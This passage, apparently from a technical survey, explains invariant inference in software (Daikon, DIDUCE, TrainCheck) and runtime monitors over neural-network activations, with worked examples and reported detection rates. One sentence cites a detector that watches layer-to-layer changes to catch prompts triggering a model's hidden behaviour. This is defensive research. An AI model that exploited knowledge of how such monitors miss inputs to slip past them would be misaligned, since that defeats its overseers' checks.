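The standard remedy in statistics, the Bonferroni correction, sets the limit by dividing the acceptable number of false reports by the number of candidates. With a million candidates, a limit of one in a million keeps the expected number of false reports to at most one. For a range of 200, that limit requires 2,757 samples, three times as many as a limit of 0.01 requires.

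The default limit has not changed, despite the advice from 2001. Daikon's user manual (2025) gives it as a confidence of 0.99, where confidence is 1 minus the chance of coincidence, so the limit on that chance is still 0.01. Users can raise the confidence limit to filter more strictly.

According to the manual, each kind of relation has its own confidence formula. For a < b, the confidence after n samples is 1 − 1/2^n, as if each sample were a coin toss. Three samples give 0.875, which is too low to pass. Seven are enough, and nine give 0.998.

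Some of Daikon's current filtering doesn't use statistics. By default, Daikon reports an upper limit on a number only if the limit is −1, 0, 1 or 2. It would therefore leave out N ≤ 13 or "this neuron's activation is at most 888.6", however strong the evidence. The default is a sensible guess about which constants matter to programmers, but anyone who wants ranges of activations would have to change it.

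### When the assumptions fail

The formula for x ≠ 0 assumes that all values in the range are equally likely. Suppose x again runs from −100 to 99, but 0 turns up only once in 10,000 samples. After 919 samples without a zero, Daikon computes the chance of seeing none as just below 0.01 and reports x ≠ 0. The true chance is 0.9999^919, or about 0.91.

Skewed values can also keep Daikon from reporting a real relation. Suppose x nearly always lies between −5 and 5 but once reaches 10,000. That one value widens the range to 10,006 integers, so Daikon would need about 46,000 samples before reporting x ≠ 0. Yet a variable that took all eleven values from −5 to 5 equally often would have only a 0.00007 chance of missing 0 in 100 samples, so 100 samples without a 0 are already strong evidence that the program avoids it.

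Ernst and colleagues acknowledge in their 2000 paper that nobody knows the true distribution of a program's variables. They conclude that a confidence's order of magnitude and how it compares with other confidences matter more than its exact value. In the example with the rare zero, however, the computed chance is about 90 times too small, so even the order of magnitude may be wrong.

The coin-toss formula for a < b has a similar weakness. If a is a random integer from 0 to 9 and b a random integer from 0 to 999, then a is smaller in more than 99% of pairs. The chance that a is smaller in seven pairs in a row is about 96%, but after seven such pairs Daikon would report the relation with a confidence of 0.992. Showing that the relation is false would take a longer run that includes a pair where a is not smaller.

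Samples may also depend on each other. Suppose a program records the outdoor temperature every second on a warm afternoon. It collects thousands of readings above zero, and the rules for repeated values don't discount them because the value keeps changing. But the readings are closer to one observation than to thousands. Recording a language model's activations at every token creates the same problem, because a thousand tokens from one article are not a thousand independent samples.

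Dependence between variables mainly causes false reports to come in clusters, without changing their expected number. If fifty variables all follow the same quantity, one unlucky run of samples can produce fifty spurious relations at once, and these can look convincing because they agree with each other. This is a particular concern in a neural network, where the neurons of a layer share their inputs.

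### What the confidence does not measure

Even with the right distribution, the test addresses only one reason for doubting a relation, which is that it may be a coincidence. The probability limit is used only to choose which relations are worth showing to the user. Ernst and colleagues state that it is not a confidence that the reported relations are correct on all possible inputs.

If the researchers had run the program on a million more arrays of 7 to 13 elements, the chance that the range N in [7..13] was a coincidence would have become negligible, but the program would still accept an array of 20 elements. More samples from the same source make coincidences less likely, but they don't correct for differences between that source and the inputs the program will receive in use.

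The probability 1/2^n is the chance of making the observations if a and b are unrelated. The chance that a and b are unrelated, given the observations, also depends on how many of the candidates were real to begin with. The two are easy to confuse because the manual describes the confidence in a < b as the likelihood that the observations "did not occur by chance". Suppose Daikon checks 1,000 real relations and a million coincidental ones, and reports all the real ones and 1% of the others. Only 9% of the 11,000 reported relations are real, although every one has a confidence of at least 0.99.

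### DIDUCE and the ranking of violations

Daikon presents relations to a programmer after the runs have finished. *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) introduced DIDUCE, a tool for Java programs that checks relations while the program runs. It starts with the strictest possible relation for each value it tracks. When a new value breaks the relation, DIDUCE reports a violation, relaxes the relation just enough to admit the value, and lets the program continue. During a training phase, it relaxes relations without reporting anything.

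DIDUCE tracks values that the program reads from or writes to objects, along with the inputs and results of procedure calls. For each one it stores the first value seen, V, and a mask, M, with one position for each binary digit. A 1 in the mask means that the digit has never changed. The mask starts with all ones, and a new value W is a violation if

(W ⊕ V) ∧ M ≠ 0

Here ⊕ marks the bits in which W and V differ, and ∧ keeps only those that have never changed before, according to the mask. To relax the relation, DIDUCE sets those bits of the mask to 0. Each violation clears at least one bit, so a 32-bit integer can cause at most 32 violations. The method also needs very little memory.

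DIDUCE assigns each relation a confidence:

confidence = number of evaluations / 2^n

where n is the number of zeros in the mask, so 2^n is the number of values that the relation accepts. The confidence is high if the program has evaluated the expression many times and seen little variation. DIDUCE reports each violation with the resulting drop in confidence, and users usually look at the largest drops first.

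Suppose a variable has been 0 or 1 in eight million evaluations. Only its last binary digit has changed, so the relation accepts two values and its confidence is four million. Then the variable becomes 2, which is 10 in binary. A second digit has now changed, so the relation accepts four values and the confidence falls to two million. The same violation after eight evaluations would have lowered the confidence from 4 to 2. The relation now also accepts 3, which the program has never produced, so DIDUCE would not report a later 3.

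### Four debugging cases

A violation much like this one exposed an error in a simulator of computer memory at Sun Microsystems. A status variable was normally 0 or 1, and the code that chose a slot for new data did not handle the rare value 2. The variable was first 2 at this point in the code 332 minutes into the monitored run. Confidence fell by over a million, the largest drop of the run.

That run produced 710 violations, not counting those from code that ran for the first time. Forty of them lowered the confidence by more than 100, and only this one was an actual error. The ranking was essential because a programmer who read the reports in chronological order would have seen hundreds of others first. The programmer still found many of the harmless violations informative because they pointed to rare situations in the simulation.

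DIDUCE monitored ten parts of the simulator in separate runs. It revealed two unknown bugs and helped find the causes of three others. It also detected that the simulated clock had moved backwards, but the warning came early, among many others, and nobody noticed the bug at the time. Early violations almost always rank low because confidence takes many evaluations to build up.

In the second case, an email program crashed on one mailbox. Hangal and Lam trained DIDUCE on mailboxes that worked and then ran it on the one that failed. Just before the crash, DIDUCE reported that a character that had always been a space (code 32) or a closing bracket (code 41) was now a line feed (code 10). The codes 32 and 41 differ in two binary digits, so the relation accepted four values, and 10 was not one of them. The fault was in the mail server, which ran on another machine and sent extra characters for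 some attachments.

The third program was a released Java library for secure connections. A programmer had spent two days on a failure that came and went with small changes in timing. DIDUCE reported that a read operation had not returned the 74 bytes it returned in every successful run, but a different number. The library's developers had wrongly assumed that a read always fills the space it is given. Hangal and Lam then searched Java's standard libraries for code that ignored this return value and found more than 80 examples, most of them probably errors.

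The last case was an experimental system for running Java programs. An assertion had failed because two counts of the files in an archive disagreed. DIDUCE pointed to the first insertion into a table where an entry already existed, which happened because the archive contained duplicate entries.

These cases show that the method can find difficult bugs, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the programs because they came across them while developing DIDUCE. One author had helped write the email program, and a graduate student in their group had written the Java system. The researchers didn't compare DIDUCE with other debugging methods or systematically count the bugs it missed. Monitoring also made the programs run 6 to 20 times slower.

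### Two kinds of confidence

Daikon and DIDUCE define confidence differently. Daikon computes a value between 0 and 1 from an assumed distribution and uses it to decide whether to report a relation. One counterexample reduces this value to zero. DIDUCE's confidence has no upper limit and doesn't come from a probability model. DIDUCE uses it to decide how prominently to report a violation, and a counterexample lowers it without discarding the relation.

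DIDUCE assumes no distribution, so it avoids the errors that skewed values cause in Daikon's formulas. But its confidence scale has no fixed meaning, so a drop of 100 may be remarkable in a short run and trivial in a long one. DIDUCE also counts every evaluation, including repeated readings of an unchanged value, so a busy loop can inflate its confidence as it inflated Daikon's sample counts.

DIDUCE ignores fractional numbers because its binary masks rarely capture anything meaningful about them, so it would need a different representation to monitor activations. Still, its ranking is more similar than Daikon's test to the suspicion scores used to check neural networks. Neither tool's confidence value measures how often a relation will fail on new inputs. Estimating that requires held-out data.

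## What to record in a network and which relations to propose

Daikon can record every variable a procedure uses and try every template on it. A large network has too many activations for that, so an analyst has to choose in advance which ones to record and which relations to propose.

### Which layer

The later layers are the natural choice for relations about the network's decision. Gopinath and colleagues record dense layers near the output (in a dense layer, every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer) because these usually contain the logic behind the decision. These layers also tend to be small in classifiers, and the last two in their digit classifier have 32 and 10 neurons.

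However, a later layer may have lost the information that made an input unusual. In the small network from the first section, the inputs (1, −1) and (4.5, 0.5) produce different activations in layer 1, (2, 0) and (4, 5), but both produce (1, 0) in layer 2, so no relation over layer 2 can distinguish them. Earlier layers preserve more of the input, including details such as brightness or camera noise that don't affect the right answer, so relations over those layers are more likely to fail to hold on harmless inputs.

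Recording every layer avoids having to choose between layers but takes a lot of storage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers, and each produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 262 MB. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of the internal vectors of this model and a similar one, estimated that storing all layers at both of the prompt positions it examined could take up to 1.57 TB, so the researchers extracted the data in stages.

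### Which position

Texts differ in length, but a template needs the same variables in every sample. The simplest solution is to record only the vector at the last token. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can use the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from it. Averaging over all tokens is an alternative, but one very unusual token in a text of 1,000 shifts the average by only a thousandth of its deviation. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens keeps such a token visible, although the maximum tends to grow with the length of the text. Treating every token as a separate sample gives far more data, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so they add less information than the same number of independent samples would.

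Images raise a similar problem. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position of the image. With 16 filters and 24 × 24 positions, it has 9,216 activations. An interval for the activation at one position reflects what the training images happened to contain there, and shifting a digit by three pixels may push the activation outside it. Recording only the largest activation of each filter leaves 16 variables, which change much less when the digit moves. These maxima serve the same purpose as Daikon's derived variables, such as the last element or the maximum of a sequence.

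### Values or on/off status

The on/off status of a layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons fits into 512 bytes, compared with 8 KB for storing their activations as two-byte values. The status of every ReLU neuron in the network also determines which linear function the network applies. But on/off status does not distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 500, and a rounding error can switch a neuron whose input is close to zero.

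Recording each activation's value preserves its size, but the analyst then has to decide how much variation is normal. Gopinath and colleagues used only on/off conditions in 2019 and later added conditions on values. In a transformer's residual stream, values are the only natural thing to record.

### Neurons, components or features

Single neurons are the easiest variables to use because they need no further processing and every relation over them refers directly to a part of the network. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

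A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated kinds of input, can cause both misses and false alarms. Suppose a neuron takes values from 3 to 5 on French text, from 8 to 10 on chess notation, and 0 on everything else. The interval learned from all three kinds of text is 0 to 10, so a 9 on French text passes the check even though it is abnormal for French. Now suppose the recordings contained French but no chess, and a second neuron that responds only to French was on whenever the first was. Chess notation then breaks this relation, although the network is working normally.

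Principal components are weighted sums of the recorded coordinates. The first follows the direction in which the recorded vectors vary most, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are uncorrelated on the recorded data, and a few hundred may describe most of the variation among thousands of coordinates. But the components that vary most are not necessarily the most meaningful. The first may mostly reflect the length of a text, and an analyst who keeps only the largest components may discard the direction in which an unusual input stands out.

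A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Features often respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language, so a person has a better chance of judging whether a relation between two of them makes sense. But the autoencoder reproduces the original vector only approximately, so relations over its features don't cover whatever it leaves out. The features may also describe activations poorly on texts unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

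Rare features also produce relations that hold only by chance. If two unrelated features are each on for one token in 10,000, they are both on for about one token in 100 million. The relation "never both on" would then have a 99% probability of holding across a million recorded tokens. An autoencoder with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs of features, and many of them could satisfy this relation by coincidence.

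An analyst who already knows which property matters can train a probe to read it from the activations and use the probe's output as a variable.

### Why exhaustive templates do not scale

A single vector of 4,096 coordinates gives

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs

and

4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094 / 6 = 11,444,858,880 triples

This is about 200,000 times the number of triples at an average program point in the C program `replace`. If Daikon fitted z = ax + by + c to each triple and stored each of the three constants in four bytes, the constants would take up 137 GB for one layer at one position. Most of these equations would fail after a few samples, but looser relations such as orderings fail more slowly. With a probability limit of 0.01, as many as 84,000 pairs could also pass a single two-variable template by coincidence, and as many as 114 million triples could pass a three-variable one.

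The search would still miss the relations that the network computes, because an equation for the input of one feed-forward neuron has 4,097 variables rather than three.

Linear algebra avoids both problems. The covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of coordinates varies together, has about 8.4 million distinct entries for this vector. An analyst can use it to compute the principal components, including the directions in which the recorded vectors hardly vary. Each of these directions gives a linear relation that can involve all 4,096 coordinates at once.

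This method also produces equations that hold only by coincidence if there are too few samples. Once their average is subtracted, 1,000 vectors span at most 999 dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 independent directions then show no variation, whatever the network computes. Each gives an equation that holds exactly on the recorded inputs, but most of these equations would probably fail on the next input.

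### From equality to tolerance

Rounding alone can break exact equations. Many language models run in bfloat16, a two-byte format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. A chip may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same model can produce slightly different activations on the same input. A single rounding can introduce a relative error of up to about 0.4%, which is 40 times the difference that Daikon tolerates by default.

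Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, measured rounding error and used it to set a tolerance. They look for faults in software that runs language models by comparing its activations with those of a trusted implementation on the same input. For each component they compute

error ratio = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

where X_T is the output of the software under test, X_R is the output of the trusted implementation at the same low precision, Y_R is its output at full precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bars denote the length of a vector. If the tested software deviates from the full-precision result by 0.02 and the trusted one does too, the ratio is about 1, and rounding explains the whole difference. If the tested software deviates by 0.3, the ratio is about 15.

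In a test with nine known faults, the faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. In every setting, at least 99% of the correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less, so a threshold of 1.5 separated the two groups well. *TTrace* (2025), a similar tool for training runs, derives its thresholds from a mathematical bound on rounding error.

A learned relation usually needs a wider tolerance, because it is only approximately true even without rounding. Two activations may rise and fall together because they respond to similar inputs, even though no equation connects them. The tolerance then has to come from the spread of the recorded data. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (2026) does this for measurements from computer networks. Its "soft invariants" each have a tolerance band and a hold rate, which is the share of recorded snapshots that satisfy the relation. For example, two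 traffic counters might agree to within 2% in 99% of snapshots. A fitted probability distribution can also distinguish a deviation just outside the band from a very large one.

The same paper uses a language model to propose templates from the names and descriptions of the measured quantities. In a neural network, this method would need variables that someone has already described, such as labelled sparse-autoencoder features.

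### Software templates and their counterparts

The main software templates all have counterparts for activations. The table shows the invariant each would produce in the small network from the inputs (1, −1), (2, −3) and (1, −3), and what happens on two new inputs.

| Software template | Activation counterpart | Learned relation | On (3, 1) | On (10, −12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Interval | 2 ≤ a₁ ≤ 5 | holds | breaks |
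| Set of values | Set of activation patterns | layer 1 is (on, off) | breaks | holds |
| Linear relation | Low-dimensional subspace | layer 1 lies on the line a₂ = 0 | breaks | holds |
| Implication | Rule | if a₁ is on and a₂ is off, the output is class 1 | does not apply | holds |
| Precondition and postcondition | Relation between layers | b₁ = 0.5a₁ | breaks | holds |

The network outputs class 1 on both new inputs. The interval flags only (10, −12), where a₁ is 22, while the pattern, the subspace and the relation between layers flag only (3, 1), where a₂ becomes active. The choice of template therefore determines which kind of unfamiliar input a check can detect.

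Continuous activations rarely repeat exactly, but patterns can, so a set of values becomes a set of patterns. A subspace is a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. In a real layer, the recorded vectors may lie close to a subspace of a few hundred dimensions, and a new vector's distance from that subspace measures how badly it violates the relation.

In software, a postcondition often compares a variable's value at a procedure's exit with its value at entry. The counterpart in a transformer compares the vector after a layer with the vector before it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors this difference. It assumes that the vectors change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary inputs and jump when an attack, such as a prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour, redirects the model.

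A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries values forward in memory units, so it also has a counterpart to the loop invariant. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) proposes linear bounds on these memory units and tries to prove them. The method loosens a bound that turns out to be false and tightens one that is true but too loose to prove the desired property of the output. The templates are linear mainly because most tools for proving properties of feed-forward networks accept linear constraints. The available provers therefore also limit the choice of template for relations meant to be proved.

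### Relations that are true by construction

Some relations hold because of how the network is built, whatever its weights and inputs:

- The output of a ReLU is never negative.
- Softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results therefore always add up to 1.
- Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. With 4,096 coordinates, the result has an average of 0 and a length of 64, the square root of 4,096, apart from a tiny constant in the formula. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias, so the fixed length holds only before that step.
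- In the small network, y₁ + y₂ is always 0, because y₁ = b₁ − b₂ and y₂ = b₂ − b₁.

A detector that searches the recordings will find these relations easily, and they will score highly on its coincidence test because every sample satisfies them. But they hold equally for a clear photograph, random noise and an adversarial example, so they provide no information about the input. Gwardys (2026) had to work around one such relation in *torchtest2*, which checks whether each parameter of a model affects the output. The check requires reducing the output to a single number. Softmax outputs always sum to 1, so if the tool simply added them, every parameter would appear to have no effect. The tool therefore multiplies the outputs by random numbers before adding them.

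If a relation of this kind breaks, the implementation has a fault. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) mentions a reported fault in which a cosine similarity function returned a value above 1, which is mathematically impossible.

Silent faults like this are common enough to matter. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 confirmed faults in a tool that rewrites models to run faster. In all of them, the rewritten model gave wrong outputs without any error message. Relations that are true by construction would catch only some of these faults. For example, the outputs of a softmax still add up to 1 when it favours the wrong class.

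Programmers can also test relations across several inputs. Gwardys replaces one item in a batch and checks that the outputs for the other items stay the same. This check exposed a fault in GCViT, a published image model whose predictions depended on which other images were in the batch.

### Trying Daikon on a numerical function

Sharmin and colleagues also tried using Daikon itself to find the conditions under which numerical functions in machine-learning libraries work safely. Daikon does not support the Python libraries, so they rewrote one function, the exponential, in C++ and recorded its unit tests. The function is safe when every element of the input matrix is below 88.72, because the exponential of anything larger is too large for the usual four-byte format. Daikon reported no relation over the matrix elements. It reported many trivial properties, such as that the return value is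 greater than x, which is always true of the exponential and therefore useless as a safety check.

This was a brief trial on a single function, and Daikon's default settings, which suppress upper limits such as 88.72, may explain part of the result. But changing the settings would not have been enough. If the recordings contain only successful runs, the largest recorded element might be 80, and Daikon would infer that limit instead. If they also contain failed runs, Daikon would not find a limit at 88.72, because it does not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

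The researchers' alternative, a soft assertion, is a classifier trained on both successful and failed runs. It indicates whether to increase or decrease an input to cause a failure, and a testing tool uses this to search for faults. The tool found faults in 13 of 15 real applications, while each of five other tools found 3. Such a classifier needs examples of failure, which recordings of ordinary inputs to a network don't provide.

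### Learning relations from training runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, had more success with automatic inference by choosing different variables. Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for faults in the process of training a network. It learns relations among function calls and the states of the model and the optimiser (the component that updates the weights), and does not examine activations. It has five main templates:

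- two variables always have equal values, though the values may change;
- one event always happens during another, such as a change in the weights during an update step;
- certain functions always run in a fixed order;
- a function's argument is always the same, or always different, across calls;
- a function's output always meets some constraint, such as having a certain shape.

The motivating case is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained on 384 processors for three and a half months. Large layers were split across processors, but each processor had its own full copy of the small normalisation layers. A fault in the optimiser caused these copies to diverge. The loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, looked normal, and the problem went unnoticed for 10 days.

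Checking that copies of the same weights are equal across processors catches this fault. The relation is false for most weights, because the processors hold different pieces of the large layers. In the recordings it failed 38 times for every success, and Daikon would have dropped it at the first failure. TrainCheck instead looks for a condition that separates the successes from the failures, and discards the relation if it finds none. Here it found that the weights are equal across processors if a flag marks them as not split.

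TrainCheck also avoids comparing every pair of variables. A small version of the BLOOM run had 104 weight variables, which give 5,356 pairs. TrainCheck groups variables by type and proposes one relation for the whole group. In a layer of activations, every coordinate has the same type, so this method would put all 4,096 in one group.

The researchers reproduced 20 real training faults, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and similar signals found 2. The faults included a missing call to reset the gradients (the numbers that determine each weight update), an input processor that passed on only the first item of each batch, and weights that diverged between processors. TrainCheck missed a fault in saving the model and a miscalculated step count that ended training too early. It also helped to find six previously unknown faults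 in popular libraries.

For these tests, the researchers learned the relations from the library's official example programs. With five randomly chosen examples, the average detection rate was 76%, partly because few examples used the specialised features where some faults occurred. On programs without known faults, the false-positive rate was below 2% after learning from five or six programs of the same kind. Relations learned from a less similar program can produce many more irrelevant violations. For one of the newly found faults, 48 of 100 reported violations were irrelevant, many of them reported because a model without ReLUs never called the ReLU function.

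TrainCheck can require exact equality because copies of the same weights should match to the last digit, and it reports a difference as small as 0.00000001. It records a hash of each array instead of the numbers themselves. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the array changes. Hashes are enough to compare two copies of a weight matrix, but they can't show whether an activation lies within an interval or how far a vector is from a subspace.

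## Learning which activation values and patterns occur in training

The simplest thing to learn about a layer is which activations it produces on the training inputs. A monitor, a check that runs alongside the network, can then warn when a new input produces activations that never occurred in training. Layers near the output produce different activations for different classes, so the monitor keeps one record of training activations per class and compares new activations with the record for the predicted class.

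Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits, and its last hidden layer has four ReLU neurons. Five training images of a 7 give the activations below. In the last column, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Training image | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |
| plain 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |
| plain 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1101 |
| 7 with a crossbar | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0011 |
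| 7 with a crossbar | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0111 |

The network also classifies a new image as a 7, with activations (3, 2, 3, 2). Each value is within the range recorded for its neuron, so the image passes the range check. But all four neurons are on, which never happened in training, so the image fails the pattern check.

### Recording on/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, run the training data through the finished network again and store the pattern of a layer near the output for each correctly classified image. They store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a structure that asks about one neuron at a time until it reaches an answer. For the four distinct patterns in the table, the diagram is:

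```
n1 on?
  yes: n2 on?
    no:  reject
    yes: n3 on?
      yes: reject
      no:  accept
  no:  n3 on?
    no:  reject
    yes: n4 on?
      no:  reject
      yes: accept
```

The diagram leaves out questions that don't affect the answer. For example, the record contains both 1100 and 1101, so n₄ doesn't matter once n₁ and n₂ are on and n₃ is off. The diagram also stores identical branches only once. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the record holds, and the new image fails at the third question.

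Because a neuron whose input is close to zero can easily switch, the monitor accepts exact matches and also any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. It adds all patterns at distance 1 by ignoring one neuron at a time. For the pattern 001, ignoring the first neuron adds 101, the second adds 011, and the third adds 000. Repeating the step adds the patterns at distance 2.

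In the example, even a radius of 1 is too large. It accepts the new image, since 1111 differs from 1101 only in n₃, and it accepts 14 of the 16 possible patterns. In a layer of 40 neurons, the same radius adds at most 40 patterns for each recorded one, out of about a trillion possible patterns.

Decision diagrams become impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a version without diagrams, which stores each pattern as a binary word and counts the positions where two words differ.

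Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where their network misclassified 119 of 10,000 validation images. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Hamming radius | Warnings | Warnings on misclassified images | Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
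| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

At radius 2, nearly a third of the images the monitor flags are misclassified, compared with 1.2% of all images. But the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. The researchers emphasize the quality of the warnings and don't report the misses.

Their other test used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images, and monitored 21 of a layer's 84 neurons for the stop sign only. Increasing the radius from 0 to 3 reduced the warnings from 32.92% of images to 4.58%, and the share of warnings that were for misclassified images rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images, so 54.54% would mean 6 of 11 warnings. Both tests used only images from the same source as the training data.

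### Enclosing the values in boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the activations' values instead. A box has one interval per neuron, from the smallest to the largest value recorded. A single box around all five sevens accepts the new image, as the ranges did above. The researchers therefore first divide each class into clusters of similar activation vectors and draw a box around each cluster. They keep adding clusters until another one would bring too little improvement. With two clusters, the example gives:

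| Box | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain sevens | 4 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| sevens with a crossbar | 0 | 0 to 1 | 5 to 6 | 4 |

The new image lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it. The monitor also rejects (60, 3, 0, 0), even though its pattern, 1100, is familiar, because 60 is far outside the interval for n₁.

A box needs only two numbers per neuron and works with any activation function. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues created boxes for four layers in 8 seconds, after 159 seconds of clustering, and checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds. A pattern monitor for just one layer took 48 seconds to create and 17 seconds to check the images. The pattern monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, but monitoring only some of the neurons, as Cheng and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

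Henzinger and colleagues tested detection on MNIST, GTSRB, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them all of the classes. They counted every wrong prediction as something to catch, whether the image belonged to a new class or to one the network had trained on. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends evaluating monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs.

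Henzinger and colleagues show their detection rates in bar charts without exact figures. In one variant, they extended the boxes with test images of the known classes. This was guaranteed to eliminate the false alarms, because a box monitor never rejects an input it learned from and they evaluated it on the same images. Detection often fell only slightly, which suggests that the original boxes were narrower than necessary.

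### How tight the record should be

Smaller boxes cause more false alarms because they enclose fewer recorded inputs. Suppose a box encloses n recorded inputs and a new input comes from the same source. For one neuron, the new activation is equally likely to take any position when all n + 1 values are sorted, so it is the smallest or largest, and outside the interval, with probability 2/(n + 1).

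MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so this probability is about 1 in 3,000 per neuron and at most 1.3% for a layer of 40 neurons. Splitting the class into ten equal clusters raises the layer's limit to about 13%. These are upper limits because the same inputs often fall outside several intervals at once, but the true rate may exceed them if the network's activations are more regular on its training images than on new ones.

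The calculation also helps explain why Henzinger and colleagues had trouble with the traffic signs. The classes they used had fewer than 1,000 training images each, and with 999 images and 84 neurons, the limit is 17% even for a single box. Because they had so few images, they used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. On MNIST with five known classes, an enlargement of about 9% was enough to remove all false alarms, but they measured this figure on the test images, so it could be too small for new ones. A percentage enlargement also has no effect on an interval of zero width, such as the one for n₃ in the plain sevens, so such a neuron needs a fixed margin instead.

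In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) study the number of clusters more closely. They divide the single large box into a grid and measure how much of the grid the smaller boxes cover. In their example with two neurons and five training vectors, two boxes cover 7 of the 25 cells, so most of the large box is empty.

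They then built 480 monitors for an MNIST network and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures. In most cases, the monitors produced very few false alarms but a great many misses. Using more clusters reduced the misses, and false alarms increased only at the finest settings. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, the number of clusters made no difference. Pictures of clothing should produce very unusual activations in a network trained on digits, so the high number of misses is a bad sign for the default settings.

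Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations of misclassified training images. If a new input falls inside both kinds of box, the monitor outputs "uncertain". This output became rare when the boxes were small enough. The researchers warn that this result may be meaningless if the clusters have shrunk to single images, because a box around one point contains only that point.

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) addresses gaps in a pattern record differently. It models the images of each MNIST class as a normal distribution and calculates the most probable patterns under that distribution. These can include patterns that no training image produced. As with a larger Hamming radius, a looser threshold for including patterns covers more test images.

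### Allowing for small changes in the input

Training images never cover every small variation in lighting or camera noise. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that this made ordinary monitors raise too many false alarms for a model vehicle on a laboratory track. For each training input, he therefore calculates the range of values each monitored activation could take if every input value changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. The monitor records this range instead of a single value.

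For example, in the small network from the first section, the input (1, −1) gives a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0. If each input value can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A box monitor records 1.8 to 2.2 for a₁ and 0 to 0.2 for a₂. A pattern monitor records that a₁ is on and that a₂ may be on or off.

The method guarantees that no input within Δ of a training input will trigger a warning, but it doesn't limit what else the monitor accepts. In the example, the pattern record now includes (on, on), which is also the pattern of the distant input (3, 1). For deeper layers, the calculated ranges can also be wider than the activations' true ranges, because the method combines the worst case for each neuron separately.

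On the track, the wider record reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. The monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before, though Cheng gives no detection rates for these conditions. With a camera taking 30 images a second, there would be about 2 false alarms a minute instead of about 11. Some of the other monitors he tried had no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning.

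Cheng also proposes using two bits per neuron, which distinguishes four ranges of activation instead of only on and off. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out that this makes Hamming distance harder to interpret. If the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for increasing ranges, 01 and 10 are neighbours but differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 are further apart but differ in only one.

### Learning new classes during use

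A fixed record becomes outdated if new kinds of object keep appearing. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, propose active monitoring, in which a person labels each input that triggers a warning. They also replace the yes/no test with a distance. For an activation vector p and a cluster with centre c, the distance is

d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

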